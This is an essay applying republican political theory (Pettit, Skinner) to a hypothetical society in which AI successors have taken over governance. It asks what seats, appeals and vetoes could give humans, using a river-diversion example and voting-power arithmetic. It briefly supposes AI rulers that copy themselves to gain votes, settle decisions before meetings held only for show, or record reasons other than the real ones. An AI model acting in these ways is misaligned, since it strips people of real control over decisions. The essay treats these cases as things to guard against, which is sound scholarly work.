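# Seats, appeals and vetoes for humans in societies run by AI successors

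## What would it mean for humans to have a voice under AI rule?

AI successors are AI systems that have taken over from humans as the main decision-makers of a civilisation. An AI-run order is a society that still includes humans but where these systems make the binding collective decisions. None exists today. Much of the discussion of such a future is about whether humans would survive it. There is also a political question, because humans might be safe and well fed under AI rule and still have no say in the decisions that shape their lives.

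Of the schools of political philosophy, republicanism, which is unrelated to any modern party of that name, has the most to offer on that side of the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* traces the tradition from Machiavelli through the English republicans to the American founders. Quentin Skinner and Philip Pettit did the most to shape its present form. Republicans take freedom to be independence from the arbitrary power of others. On Pettit's version, people living under a government are free only if they can effectively contest its decisions. To contest a decision is to challenge it, before or after it takes effect, on grounds that the decision-maker must answer.

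Suppose AI successors run the economy, the energy supply and most of the administration. Humans survive, with some land, resources or legal protection. The capability gap (the difference in understanding, speed and power between the AI successors and the humans they govern) is wide. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes three ways humans could lose out to powerful AI. Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a decent daily life, with food, shelter and social ties. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the course of civilisation. Domination is illegitimate power held by AI systems over humans. The humans in this scenario have escaped incapacitation, but whether they have escaped disenfranchisement and domination depends on what say they have.

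All of this concerns a future that may never arrive. Bales says the case for expecting AI systems to gain so much power is speculative, and he guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. He also notes disagreement among the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on AI. Yann LeCun has dismissed the existential threat as "preposterously ridiculous", while Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton take it seriously.

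Humans would also need AI successors that are well disposed towards them to have a voice, since hostile ones would grant none. Bales mostly assumes AI systems with no concern for human flourishing, but he allows in a footnote that if only some of them cared about humans, those that did might build safeguards for humans. An AI-run order with real institutions for humans would presumably have come about in a similar way.

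Humans would still disagree with AI successors that meant them well. Suppose a well-meaning council of AI successors manages land and energy, and proposes to divert much of the river that supplies a human region to cool computing plants. The council has weighed the humans' farms and household water against the plants and judged that the plants matter more, perhaps even for the humans' long-run good, but the people of the region think it is wrong.

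### Interference and domination

Interference, in the republican sense, is an intentional act that removes, replaces or worsens the options another agent can choose from. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) also counts misrepresenting an option, and credibly threatening to do any of these things. A farmer who irrigates from the river loses that option if the channel runs dry. If the council leaves a trickle and charges for it, it replaces the option with a more expensive one. If the council told farmers that summer flows would hold up when its own models predicted otherwise, it would interfere with their choice of crop even before any pumping began.

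A drought with the same effects would not be interference, because nobody brings it about. In 1996 Pettit described interference as "a more or less intentional attempt to worsen an agent's situation of choice", a phrase that Hamilton (2025) adopts in *Digital Domination*. The council may not fit that description, because it wants cold water and is not trying to worsen anyone's situation. In the 2026 paper, however, Pettit doesn't mention attempts to worsen and requires only that the interfering agent act knowingly. The council meets that requirement because it knows what will happen downstream.

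Domination is exposure to another's power to interfere when one does not control that power, whether or not the other ever uses it. Pettit's best-known definition dates from 1997, and Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies it to superintelligent machines. One agent dominates another to the extent that it has:

1. a capacity to interfere,
2. on an arbitrary basis,
3. in certain choices that the other could make.

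Because the first condition concerns capacity, the council may dominate the region even if it has proposed nothing and left the river alone for fifty years. Pettit applies this only to agents that already have the power to interfere, not to agents that might one day acquire it. AI successors therefore dominate nobody at present, because none exist, but the people on the river live with a council that already operates the sluices.

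The third condition ties domination to particular choices. Pettit is most concerned with what he calls the basic liberties, the choices that matter for flourishing in a given society, such as managing one's own affairs, moving house or getting access to material resources. For a farming region, access to water surely counts as one. One of his examples is similar to the river case. A local council dominates the residents of one quarter if it has the power to discriminate against them.

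The council would probably count as an agent capable of domination on Pettit's account. Pettit treats a system as an agent if it can reliably bring about a goal across varied circumstances, guided by its representations of those circumstances, and he adds that a dominating agent must be aware of its power. AI successors that plan a region's water would be agents almost by definition, and they could hardly govern without being aware of their power. Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, whose argument Hamilton reports, think that algorithms cannot be dominating agents because they have no wills or intentions. That may be true of a program that sorts loan applications, but it is hard to defend for the council.

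### The kind master

The example republican theorists use most is the slave of a kind master. The law lets the master treat his slaves more or less as he pleases, but he happens to be good-natured and leaves them alone. If freedom is simply the absence of interference, these slaves are largely free, and freer than the slaves of a cruel master. A slave would also become freer over time by learning to read his master's temper and stay on his good side. Many people find these conclusions hard to accept.

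On Pettit's republican view, a slave with a kind master is still dominated, because he can do as he likes only with his master's permission. The master's goodwill is an internal check, which he can drop by changing his mind. In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, Simpson (2017) argues that Pettit is therefore committed to requiring an external check, one that does not depend on what the master happens to want, to end the domination. Simpson himself goes on to reject that requirement. A well-disposed AI council would be in the same position as the kind master. Its kindness might be deeper and steadier than any human's, but it would still be an internal check.

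Some philosophers reject the diagnosis. Goldwater argues that the supposed cases of unfreedom without interference do involve interference. Others regard non-domination as an obscure name for being secure against interference. If they are right, the people on the river mainly need to know how likely the council is to leave the water alone, and a council of steady enough character might be all the protection they need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the republican reply that such a master can become a better person without becoming any less of a master. The two camps may still want many of the same institutions, though the critics can value seats, appeals and vetoes only as ways of making bad outcomes rarer.

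### What "arbitrary" means

The second condition in the definition is the hardest to understand. Power is "arbitrary" when it is unchecked, even if its use is predictable or just. A slave who can predict his master's every mood is no freer for it. Pettit distinguishes an arbitrary power of interference, which is an unchecked one, from a power of arbitrary interference, which suggests a complaint about how someone uses the power. The council could decide wisely about water every time and its power would still be arbitrary in the first sense.

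So what would make that power non-arbitrary? *What is arbitrary power?* (2017) sets out three answers and raises objections to each. For the political theorist Frank Lovett, power is arbitrary insofar as it is unconstrained. In Pettit's early work, it is arbitrary insofar as nothing forces it to track the interests of the people subject to it. In his later work, it is arbitrary insofar as those people do not control it. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy plays down the shift, and treats Pettit's later preference for the word "uncontrolled" as a gain in clarity with no change of view.)

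These answers differ in the river case. Suppose the council works under a strict public water code that other AI successors wrote and reliably enforce. Its power is then much less arbitrary on Lovett's account. If the code also compels the council to protect human interests, the arrangement might meet Pettit's early standard too. But the humans have no part in writing or enforcing the code, so on the later account the council dominates them as much as before. The later account is the relevant one for a question about human voice, so "arbitrary" here means "not controlled by those affected".

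Control of this kind and domination both come in degrees, so an institution might considerably reduce the council's domination of the region without ending it.

### Being heard is not yet control

When people say that a group "has a voice", they may mean any of four things, and the differences matter a good deal here.

Voice, in the strict sense, is a recognised opportunity to state a view or objection to those who decide. It is the weakest form of participation. If a council holds a hearing about a river and farmers explain what the river means to them, the council has done its duty whatever it does next.

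The farmers have influence only if what they say changes what the council does, for example if it halves the diversion after the hearing. A kind council might give way often, and its human subjects might come to feel that they were in charge.

They would be wrong, on Pettit's view, if the council gave way only because it chose to. As Simpson summarises the idea, people control a more powerful party when it can interfere only on terms they impose and in a direction they have the influence to determine. Influence falls short of control if it lacks direction. The farmers' protests might reliably change the plan, for example, but only by sending the council to drain another river they also need. Influence also falls short if it depends on the council's permission, because the council could stop listening tomorrow. In *Democratic control*, Pettit (2013) therefore calls for popular influence that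 is "individualized, unconditioned and efficacious" and that pushes government in a direction people find acceptable.

Control in this sense is shared, and it does not guarantee that anyone gets their way. Pettit imagines residents who learn that the state will build a prison in their backyard. If they have an equal share in an adequate system of popular control, they have reason to regard the decision as tough luck rather than the work of a hostile will. The people on the river could lose in the same way, and their loss would not show that the council dominated them.

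Enforcement is whatever makes a decision-maker comply with a successful objection even when it doesn't want to. Pettit similarly distinguishes constraints that a constitution forces on officials from ideals that officials honour because they think they should. In a human state, citizens ultimately supply this force by being ready to vote governments out, protest, disobey and, as a last resort, revolt. Humans ruled by far more capable AIs may have no equivalent, which is why Sparrow thinks that even a friendly superintelligence would dominate them.

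As long as the council is willing to grant what the farmers ask, an observer would struggle to tell these conditions apart. Even if the farmers prevailed at every hearing for twenty years, humans could have full control of the river or none. The difference would show when the council badly wants the water, has listened to every objection, remains unpersuaded, and has the means to go ahead.

### Seats, appeals and vetoes on the river

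Three devices could give humans a formal place in a society run by AI. A guaranteed seat is a place in a decision-making body that humans fill by right, however few or weak they are. A right of appeal lets humans take a decision to a court, tribunal, assembly or the public, which can review it and require an answer to their objections. A veto lets humans stop a decision, or only delay it if the veto is suspensive.

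If the people of the region had seats on the council, they would learn of the diversion while it was still a proposal. Their representatives could ask why the plants must be on this river, suggest another site or cooling method, and vote against the plan. They would certainly be heard and might influence the decision. But if AI successors held most of the seats and voted together, the plan would still pass.

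An appeal would usually come after the council had decided. The farmers might argue before a tribunal that the council had used the wrong figures for summer flow, or had ignored a promise it made when the region was settled. The council would have to answer those points, which a hearing would not require, and the tribunal might send the plan back or strike it down. But the farmers would need to find a flaw that the tribunal recognised, and preferring to keep the river might not count as one. Much would also depend on who sat on the tribunal, and on whether the farmers could follow the council's reasoning well enough to find its mistakes.

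With a veto, the farmers would not have to argue their case. Their region's representatives would refuse, and under the rules the river would stay where it was. A suspensive veto would delay the plan by perhaps a year, during which the council might reconsider or the farmers might prepare for less water. Of the three devices, an absolute veto comes closest to control, but it can only block decisions. The farmers could use it to keep the water in the river, but not to get a new reservoir.

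Seats, appeals and vetoes are all entitlements under the rules of the AI-run order, and the AI successors operate the machinery that carries out its decisions. If a region's human representatives vetoed a river diversion and the council opened the sluices anyway, the riverbed would be dry even though the veto was valid. Enforcement would have to come from something other than the veto itself.

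## What is contestatory democracy, and what must be in place for it to work?

Contestatory democracy is Pettit's term for a system in which citizens can challenge what a government does as well as choose who governs. He designed it for human states, but it is still useful for the people on the river because it describes in some detail how ordinary people can control a power much stronger than any of them, and the conditions a society must meet first.

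### Authors and editors

Pettit (2002), in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, prefers to think of democracy as a way to put public reasons in charge, rather than as the means by which a people imposes its collective will, as many people think of it. Public reasons are considerations that everyone in a society recognises as relevant to deciding its common affairs and expects everyone else to recognise too. They emerge as people argue about policy. Two neighbours may weigh flood safety against cost differently, but they can have the argument only because both accept that these things matter. If they can't agree on the weights, public reasons may still support a fair way of settling the issue, such as a vote, an umpire or a lottery.

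In *Depoliticizing Democracy*, Pettit (2004) rules out the bare claim that a policy would give one's own group an advantage, and appeals to ideals that others do not share. The considerations that qualify include the general prosperity of the society and complaints from one group that the others accept as reasonable, for instance that a measure will make life difficult for people in rural areas. The farmers' complaint about their river is of this second kind.

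A government can then make two kinds of mistake. A false negative is a failure to notice a policy that public reasons would support. For example, the council might never think of a small reservoir in the hills that would supply both the computing plants and the farms. A false positive is a policy that the government adopts as if public reasons supported it, when it serves only a faction. The diversion would be a false positive if the council chose it because the AI systems that run the plants had lobbied for it, and cooling with seawater would have suited everyone better.

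Elections are Pettit's main guard against false negatives. Politicians who compete for votes have a motive to look for policies that people would welcome, and the prospect of the next election gives the winners a reason to keep their promises. Pettit calls the people's power to originate laws and policies, mainly through elections, authorial control. But elections can let false positives through, either because a majority tramples on a minority or because insiders with money, office or connections secretly influence policy. So people also need editorial control, the power to contest laws and policies and have them amended or rejected. The electorate exercises authorial control as a whole, while individuals and groups exercise editorial control separately. Pettit likens the two forms of control to natural selection, in which mutation generates variants and the environment tests them.

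One of Pettit's examples comes from Tasmania, which until the mid-1990s refused to join the rest of Australia in removing certain forms of discrimination against gay people. The state's politicians appeared to have a majority behind them, so elections offered little hope. But the Australian federal government had signed a United Nations convention that prohibited such discrimination, which gave it the legal authority to overrule the state. Pettit counts the result as a gain for Tasmanian democracy because it upheld a challenge that the elected majority had dismissed. But it also depended on a federal government with authority over the Tasmanian parliament, and the people on the river may have no higher authority to turn to.

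Editors of this kind work by argument, and they can argue only with an author whose decisions hang together. Pettit uses this point against government by constant referendum. Suppose three residents vote on three linked statements, and each of them votes consistently:

| | The plants need more water | If they need it, the river should supply it | The river should supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident A | Yes | No | No |
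| Resident B | No | Yes | No |
| Resident C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority has accepted both premises and rejected the conclusion that follows from them. Pettit cites a proof he wrote with Christian List that no procedure can rule out such results if it must work for every combination of individual judgments and treats all voters and all issues even-handedly. Such a set of judgments has no reasoning behind it for anyone to contest. Pettit concludes that the people should author their laws mostly through representatives, who can notice an inconsistency and repair it.

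A council of AI successors might do well on this count. It could presumably keep its decisions consistent across thousands of related issues and give its reasons for each. The farmers might find it easier to argue with than many human parliaments. But if its members simply voted on each issue in turn, the council would have the same problem as the three residents.

### Three forms of editorial control

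Pettit takes the editor metaphor quite literally, and finds that newspaper editors control what their writers publish in three ways.

An editor who prints an article unchanged still has virtual control over it, because she could have stopped it. Suppose the council announces that it will dredge a stretch of the river, and the farmers read the plan, find nothing wrong with it and raise no objection. They still had virtual control over the dredging if an objection from them would have stopped it.

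Writers also censor themselves because they know what the editor will not print, and this gives her inhibitory control. The farmers would have this control if the council's planners dropped plans for a larger diversion to avoid an appeal they expected.

Interventional control is the visible kind, in which the editor rejects a piece, amends it or negotiates changes with the writer. The farmers would exercise it if they challenged the diversion before a tribunal and the tribunal halved it for the summer months.

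Interventional control is the only kind in which the people cause anything. Under virtual and inhibitory control, Pettit explains, what the government does depends on what people would have done if their views had been different. This makes both kinds very hard to verify. If ten years pass on the river without an appeal, the council may be governing within limits that the farmers set, or the farmers may have given up. If a planner drops a scheme, it is hard to tell whether the reason was fear of an appeal or kindness.

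Even an open challenge can succeed formally and change nothing. *What kind of democracy should we want?* (White, 2014) describes a 2012 campaign against a welfare bill by a network of sick and disabled people in Britain. The House of Lords, the unelected second chamber that revises legislation, voted for several significant amendments. The government then forced the bill through by invoking financial privilege, a doctrine under which it claimed that the elected House of Commons could ignore the amendments. White concludes that the Lords had turned out not to be a point of contestatory power at all, though the campaigners could not have known this for certain until they won there.

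### Reactive and proactive contestation

Reactive contestation works through people's reactions to particular decisions, or through a government's expectation of those reactions. It includes appeals to courts, tribunals and ombudsmen (officials who investigate complaints against public bodies), as well as the informal pressure of public opinion. Pettit thinks public opinion can control a government to a serious degree if the media are independent and people are quick to complain. He borrows a phrase from the eighteenth-century thinker Adam Ferguson, who praised the "refractory and turbulent zeal" of such a public. Most people don't have time for this, so opposition parties and campaigning organisations do much of the contesting for them. Pettit suspects that the campaigners matter more than the elected opposition.

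Proactive contestation puts rules in place beforehand, so that people have less to react to. A newspaper editor does the same when she issues a style guide. Pettit describes three sorts of measure:

- Constitutional constraints forbid what people would certainly contest. The region's constitution might guarantee a minimum summer flow.
- Depoliticising measures give a decision to an appointed body because those in power would be tempted to decide it badly. Central banks and electoral commissions are his usual examples. An independent office might measure the river, so that the council did not supply the figures for its own case.
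- Consultative measures oblige a government to ask people before it decides. Pettit likes James Fishkin's deliberative opinion poll, in which perhaps three hundred randomly chosen people study and discuss an issue before giving their views.

Proactive measures look especially attractive when the AI successors are far more capable than humans, since humans could hardly keep up with every decision of a much faster government. But if the AI successors wrote the constitution and appointed the measuring office, the people on the river would have no control over the measures that protect them. Pettit (2025), in *The what, the why and the how of democracy*, therefore wants the constitution itself to be under equally shared popular control, and ideally to be amendable only by a supermajority drawn from conflicting sectors of society, so that no one group can capture it. In an AI-run order, the corresponding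 rule would let neither the humans nor the AI successors amend the constitution alone.

### Three preconditions

On Pettit's account, contestation by argument, rather than by force or defiance, has three preconditions. There must be a stock of public reasons. People must be able to see what the government is doing and how it justifies its actions. And the different groups in society must trust the forums that hear challenges (courts, tribunals, assemblies or publics) to uphold the objections that have merit and reject the rest. Pettit assumes all three when he describes contestation in a human democracy, but they are much less safe to assume between humans and AI successors.

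Humans and AI successors would probably share some public reasons. Both could recognise that a forecast should be accurate, that like cases deserve like treatment, that the council should keep its promises and that waste is bad. A farmer might win an argument on any of these grounds. It is less clear whether AI successors would accept a family's attachment to its valley as a relevant consideration or treat it as an ideal that others do not share. Pettit expects the stock of public reasons to build up as a by-product of public debate. If the AI successors debated mostly among themselves, they would settle which considerations counted, and humans would have to phrase their objections accordingly. But the stock can change. Pettit (2019), in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, points out how the significance of equality shifted in the United States when the "separate but equal" doctrine was rejected.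 Humans who took part in the debate could also hope to change which considerations counted.

Transparency is the easiest of the three to imagine. The council could publish every measurement, forecast and draft behind the diversion, which is more than most human governments do. Pettit suggests requiring decision-making bodies to record the reasons that "allegedly" ground their choices. The word "allegedly" matters because the council might record one set of reasons and act on another. Farmers would also need to understand the record, which is a large problem in itself.

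Trust seems hardest to establish. The farmers would see a tribunal of AI successors as a judge in its own cause, and the council would see a tribunal of farmers the same way. Both might trust a mixed tribunal if neither side had picked all the members. Pettit cites evidence from Tom Tyler and his associates that people tend to be content with a ruling if they think the process is impartial, whether or not they like the result. This is encouraging for a tribunal that really is impartial, but it also means that one that only seemed impartial could keep the region content for a long time. AI successors that understood people well might be good at designing such a tribunal.

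Protest outside the formal channels requires a different kind of trust. People must be confident that officials will resign or reverse a policy once it becomes common belief that they acted on bad grounds. It is hard to say what resignation would mean if the council's members were copies of a single system.

### From forced tracking to shared control

Pettit's shift from tracking people's interests to giving them control also changed the role of contestation. In *Republicanism* (1997), as White quotes it, a republic is a state "forced to track the common interests of its citizens". Elections and contestation force the state to do this, but under this definition an outside party could too. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit requires that the people themselves control the state, through an influence that is individualised, unconditioned and efficacious.

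In Pettit's usage, influence is individualised if every citizen has an equal share in it, unconditioned if it does not depend on the goodwill of the government or anyone else, and efficacious if it is strong enough to leave no room for an alien will. In *Guarding Against Imperium*, Nicholas Dzoba traces part of the change to Pettit's critics. He says Pettit introduced the idea of "counter control" in 2008 and 2012 to answer analytical objections from liberal theorists.

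Power can interfere with you without dominating you if it acts on your terms. Suppose you spend too much on impulsive weekends abroad, so you give a friend your passport and tell him to return it only at a week's notice. If you beg for it on Friday and he refuses, he interferes with you but doesn't dominate you. Pettit admits that a state differs from this friend, since you never set it up, it has power over many other people, and you could never all agree on its instructions. He replies that the state system is a legacy of history and not something anyone imposed on you, and that you can't fairly complain about sharing control with others who have the same stake in it. Instead of unanimous instructions, he looks for a system of influence that everyone can use equally and that produces constraints everyone can accept.

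Neither reply fits AI successors well. If they seized power, they imposed the relationship, and fairly recently. The appeal to history would be more plausible if humans had handed over one function after another until they controlled little. Sharing control equally may not reassure humans much, since they would share it with the AI successors, who might greatly outnumber them.

Pettit also imagines a ruling committee that closely resembles a well-disposed AI council. Its members argue only from considerations that really are relevant to everyone, and they can defend every decision on those grounds. He calls the scenario "other-worldly". He says people would have no complaint about the grounds for the committee's decisions but would still have one about its power, because nothing forces it to decide this way. It dominates them until other people can make it increasingly hard for the committee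 to do anything else. AI successors could easily offer good results and expert, virtuous rule, but Pettit also denies that these are enough to make a state legitimate.

Pettit turns the idea from his prison example into a general test of how much control is enough, which he calls the tough-luck test. A state passes if people who lose out from a decision have reason to regard it as they would a hailstorm. Pettit said in 2025 that the losers have no reason for resentment if the system of control forces every decision to register and balance rival claims, including their own. The test still allows officials some discretion.

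The test is about what people have reason to feel, which matters a great deal under AI rule. The people on the river might stop resenting the council's decisions and come to see them as something like the weather, because they had no hope of influencing them. The council would still fail the test. To pass, it would have to be subject to a system in which the farmers' objections could have stopped the diversion on the same terms as anyone else's.

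### Is contestation democratic enough?

Pettit's model has critics on two sides, and both criticisms bite harder when the rulers are AI successors.

John McCormick, a more populist republican, objects that Pettit worries so much about tyrannical majorities that his checks and balances produce an aristocratic republic, in which ordinary people may object but elites keep the initiative. In *Machiavellian Democracy*, McCormick reads Machiavelli as a guide to how common people might control elites, and explores remedies including political trials in which the whole citizenry acts as the final judge. White reports that McCormick would also give the United States a modern version of the Roman tribunate. Each year, 51 citizens chosen by lot, none from the wealthiest tenth and none with a significant record of political office, would set their own agenda, could veto a few government decisions, and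 could put at least one proposal to a national referendum.

Pettit could fairly reply that his citizens also vote, so in principle they keep the initiative. He also says that the bodies that hear challenges often become sources of new proposals. White thinks Pettit is right to worry about majority tyranny and McCormick about rule by the wealthy, and suggests that new tribunes could add to the institutions Pettit wants. Pettit's reply is weaker in an AI-run order, because AI successors would hold the initiative by definition, whereas McCormick needs evidence that elites dominate despite elections. A human tribunate with its own agenda would be one of the few ways for humans to take back some of that initiative.

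Richard Bellamy objects to the courts and commissions in *Political Constitutionalism*. He argues that elections between competing parties and majority rule are enough to protect rights, and that they do it better than judges. He considers judicial review (the power of courts to strike down laws) itself a form of arbitrary rule, because the judges are not accountable to the people. On this view, a farmer who takes the council to a tribunal is only moving from one uncontrolled power to another.

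Pettit had in effect answered the objection that unelected bodies are undemocratic in 2004. He concedes that they would be if democracy meant carrying out the collective will, but argues that they may be indispensable if it means governing according to public reasons, because politicians can't be trusted to draw their own electoral boundaries or hear complaints about their own laws. Judges who had to stand for election would also have a motive to please voters instead of applying the law. Parliament can still keep "hands-off" control over the commissions it sets up.

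Other defenders of judicial review try to make it look less like government by judges. Tom Hickey, in a rejoinder to Bellamy, denies that he treats courts as another venue for authoring laws, and describes politics as working over both the short and the long term. In a separate article, he addresses the accusation that supporters of judicial review think judges know best, and looks to republican thought for a case based on legitimacy instead. A case based on legitimacy is also the right kind to look for in a society run by AI successors. The argument that a tribunal should decide because it knows best would apply even more strongly to the successors, and would justify their rule over humans as well as their rulings.

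Pettit and Bellamy disagree mainly about whether unelected judges ultimately answer to the people. In a human democracy, voters at least elected the parliament that set up the commission. A tribunal in a society run by AIs might have no link to human voters, however indirect. Bellamy's objection would then be correct, but his remedy would be of little use, because humans could not vote the rulers out.

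### Editing laws one never writes

In Pettit's model, citizens are both authors and editors of the law, because those who appeal against a law also belong to the electorate that chose the legislature. If they dislike everything on offer, they can vote for someone who promises something else. The people on the river would only be editors. They could challenge what the council wrote, perhaps successfully, but they could not write anything themselves.

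Republicans have sometimes divided the roles on purpose. James Harrington, a seventeenth-century English republican, wanted a small aristocratic senate to propose measures and a more popular assembly to accept or reject them. Pettit finds it quite tolerable that people have no authorship role in international organisations, whose officials nobody elects. National governments join such bodies because they expect to gain, so they will keep looking for mutually beneficial ventures. The officials serve limited terms, which makes it hard for a clique to take over. And governments, which are few and powerful, are better placed to contest an international body than citizens are to contest their own state.

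None of these assurances carries over easily. No outside government would be looking for policies on behalf of the people on the river. The council might serve indefinitely. The humans contesting its decisions would be far weaker than the council, whereas the governments in Pettit's account are comparatively strong.

People who can only reject proposals can't add better ones. Suppose the council considers three plans: divert the river, pump groundwater from under the farms, or move the farmers to another valley. The farmers contest all three and win every time, which leaves the river as it was. If it is silting up and a third of the fields are already dry, they are still losing their farms. A reservoir in the hills would have saved the farms, but it was never among the plans. In terms of Pettit's comparison with natural selection, the environment can't select a mutation that never occurred.

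The victims of a false positive can point to a decision and appeal against it, but a false negative leaves no decision to challenge, and the people may not even know what they have missed. AI successors that cared about humans might search for good policies more thoroughly than any parliament, and the region could do very well as a result. It would then depend entirely on the AIs continuing to search, and its people could not use appeals to make them search harder.

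Pettit's own work suggests some ways round this. He cites Oliver MacDonagh's study of Victorian Britain, where cycles of publicised abuse, popular outrage and government response improved conditions in factories and on emigrant ships, and the treatment of children. MacDonagh maintained that governments acted because they feared seeming unresponsive, not because reformers had been elected. Editors can also become something like co-authors when they negotiate over a text. So if the farmers had enough power to block the council's plans, they might agree to a smaller diversion in exchange for a reservoir. But this works only if they think of the reservoir themselves and the council needs their consent enough to bargain.

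Losing the power to elect their rulers would also weaken people's ability to contest decisions. Contestation needs freedom of information, speech and association, and Pettit argues that elections commit everyone to these freedoms even when the elections fail to select the best candidates. Rulers who never stand for election don't have that commitment. If the council restricted what the farmers could publish about the river, the farmers could contest the restriction only with whatever freedom of speech they had left.

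The most direct fix would be a right of initiative. The rules could require the council to consider any proposal that enough humans had signed, and to answer it publicly with reasons. The farmers could then at least put the reservoir on the list, though the council would still decide whether to build it.

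## What would guaranteed seats give a human minority?

A representative with a guaranteed seat on the council could put the hill reservoir on the agenda without collecting signatures. She could also speak and vote for it. If the AI successors preferred to divert the river, they would outvote her, and they could do so again every year.

### Permanent losers

Losing votes is ordinary in a democracy, and majority rule has several advantages. Hobbs (2017), in *Democratic Theory and Constitutional Design*, cites a proof that majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two options that always gives a result, ignores who cast which vote, favours neither option, and lets one changed vote break a tie.

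People who lose a vote usually accept majority rule because they expect to win on other issues. The political scientist Robert Dahl thought majorities in a large and varied society were unstable, with minorities joining forces on one issue and splitting on the next. A minority that cares intensely about one policy can also trade its support on other issues for votes on that policy.

Hobbs replies that this picture fits interest groups, which people join and leave, much better than groups they are born into. He quotes Melissa Williams, who describes membership in groups of the second kind as "involuntary, immutable, and dichotomous". His example is the Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples of Australia, who are too few to steer national politics and whose demands the majority often ignores. Even their victories can provoke a backlash, as a 1993 law on native land title did. He argues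 that when the same group keeps losing, collective self-rule has become self-rule by the majority alone.

Humans in an AI-run order would fit Williams's description even better. A farmer can't become an AI successor, and although the successors might disagree about cooling methods, none of them needs the water to drink. The jurist Hans Kelsen thought that a minority with no influence could stop taking part, and that the majority would then no longer be a majority. But AI successors that can run the economy without humans would lose little from a boycott.

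Rousseau had a more comforting answer for people who lose a vote. He argued that the result shows they were wrong about the general will, so they are still ruling themselves. Hobbs rejects this because nobody in a diverse society has the insight needed to identify such a will. AI successors might claim to have that insight, and they would have better credentials than any human lawgiver. If they did, they would outvote the farmers and also tell them that they had misunderstood their own interests.

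### Voters who can copy themselves

Human majorities and minorities usually change size slowly. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that with enough hardware, software could go through centuries' worth of population growth in a fraction of a human lifetime. If a thousand AI citizens lived beside a million humans and doubled in number every month, they would outnumber the humans after ten months, and by about a thousand to one after twenty. Shulman and Bostrom say that ordinary democratic principles would entitle such a supermajority to political control, including control over welfare payments and property rights.

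The proposed remedy comes from a thought experiment in which humans can duplicate themselves at will. People would presumably change the constitution so that elections did not go to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". One option is to require anyone who creates copies to share their vote with those copies. If an AI planner turned itself into a thousand planners, each would then have a thousandth of a vote.

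That rule would remove the electoral reward for copying, but someone would have to decide what counts as a copy. A developer could alter each new system slightly and register it as a new citizen. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) doubt that there is a clear answer to how many persons make up a system that can duplicate itself and then merge the duplicates.

Guaranteed seats avoid the counting problem. If humans hold ten of a council's hundred seats whatever the size of either population, the AI successors can't gain seats by multiplying. Australia's constitution similarly gives every state equal representation in the Senate, so Tasmania has the same number of senators as states with far more people. A fixed share is probably the best reason for humans to ask for seats as well as votes.

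### A claim to more than an equal vote

Pettit discussed the claims of minorities in *Minority Claims Under Two Conceptions of Democracy* (2000), a chapter in a collection on the rights of indigenous peoples. The case for reserved seats depends heavily on which conception of democracy one starts from. If democracy is purely electoral, humans who had an equal vote and lost have no remaining grounds for complaint, and reserved seats look like a privilege.

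Pettit, who wants contestation as well as elections, observes that few people would happily call a regime democratic if it had impeccable elections but no viable opposition or independent judiciary. If contestation is part of democracy, a group with an equal vote can still lack something that others have. Farmers whose objections never get a proper answer are in that position, and could ask for seats to make up for it. But the argument supports seats only as far as they help humans contest decisions.

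### Ten votes in a hundred

Suppose three blocs of AI successors hold 40, 35 and 15 votes on the council, humans hold 10, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. The Banzhaf measure of voting power counts how often a member's vote turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Each AI bloc can vote yes or no, so the three can vote in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways.

| AI blocs voting yes | AI votes in favour | Total if humans also vote yes | Effect of the human votes |
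|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | None, the proposal fails |
| 40 | 40 | 50 | None, the proposal fails |
| 35 | 35 | 45 | None, the proposal fails |
| 15 | 15 | 25 | None, the proposal fails |
| 40 and 35 | 75 | 85 | None, the proposal passes |
| 40 and 15 | 55 | 65 | None, the proposal passes |
| 35 and 15 | 50 | 60 | Decisive |
| All three | 90 | 100 | None, the proposal passes |

Humans are decisive in one case out of eight, when the blocs of 35 and 15 vote yes and the bloc of 40 votes no. By the same count, the largest AI bloc is decisive in five cases and the other two in three each, so the bloc of 15 is as powerful as the bloc of 35. Humans have two-thirds as many votes as the bloc of 15 but only a third of its power.

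If one vote moved from the smallest AI bloc to the humans, leaving 14 and 11, humans would be decisive in two cases instead of one, because they and the largest bloc would together have exactly the 51 votes needed to win. Humans would then have as much power as the bloc of 35. Anyone negotiating for human seats should work out the winning combinations before agreeing to a percentage of seats.

The Banzhaf measure gives all eight cases equal weight, as if each bloc tossed a coin. AI successors that had similar training, or that were copies of one system, might agree much more often than that. If they voted together on nine decisions in ten and independently on the tenth, humans would be decisive in one decision out of eighty. If they always agreed, only the first and last rows of the table would ever occur, and humans would never be decisive. Extra seats wouldn't help much either, since even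 49 human votes are worth nothing against a united bloc of 51. (A veto would make the humans on this council matter without any extra seats.)

Even in the one favourable case, the humans could easily lose their influence. Suppose the blocs of 35 and 15 want the diversion and the bloc of 40 opposes it. The humans could vote no and keep the river, or trade their votes for a smaller diversion and a reservoir. But if they asked for too much, the bloc of 35 could make a deal with the bloc of 40 instead, for a total of 75 votes.

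### What members can do without winning

A member who loses every vote still sees plans early, and she might hear the AI blocs argue and learn that one of them distrusted the forecast for summer flow. People outside could not easily discover that, and knowing it might help the farmers decide where to direct their appeal.

The council would have to deliberate and decide in the meeting itself, though. AI successors could settle everything among themselves in a fraction of a second and then hold the meeting only for show. To prevent this, the rules might make a decision valid only if the council's own record includes the reasons for it and the objections to it, and require papers to go out early enough for humans to read them.

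Guaranteed seats let human members put their objections on the record at the time, so that nobody can later claim that the region agreed. The record also preserves evidence. Suppose the council must answer members' questions in writing before a vote. A human member asks how much water will pass the farms in August if the plants run at full load, and the council gives a figure. If the channel is dry that month, the farmers can compare the figure with what happened, and a tribunal can ask how the council arrived at it.

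The power to force a reply is probably the most useful power for a minority with no hope of winning votes, because it commits the council to reasons that others can check. But the council could reply with four thousand accurate pages or a polite refusal to speculate, so someone else would have to judge whether it had answered the question.

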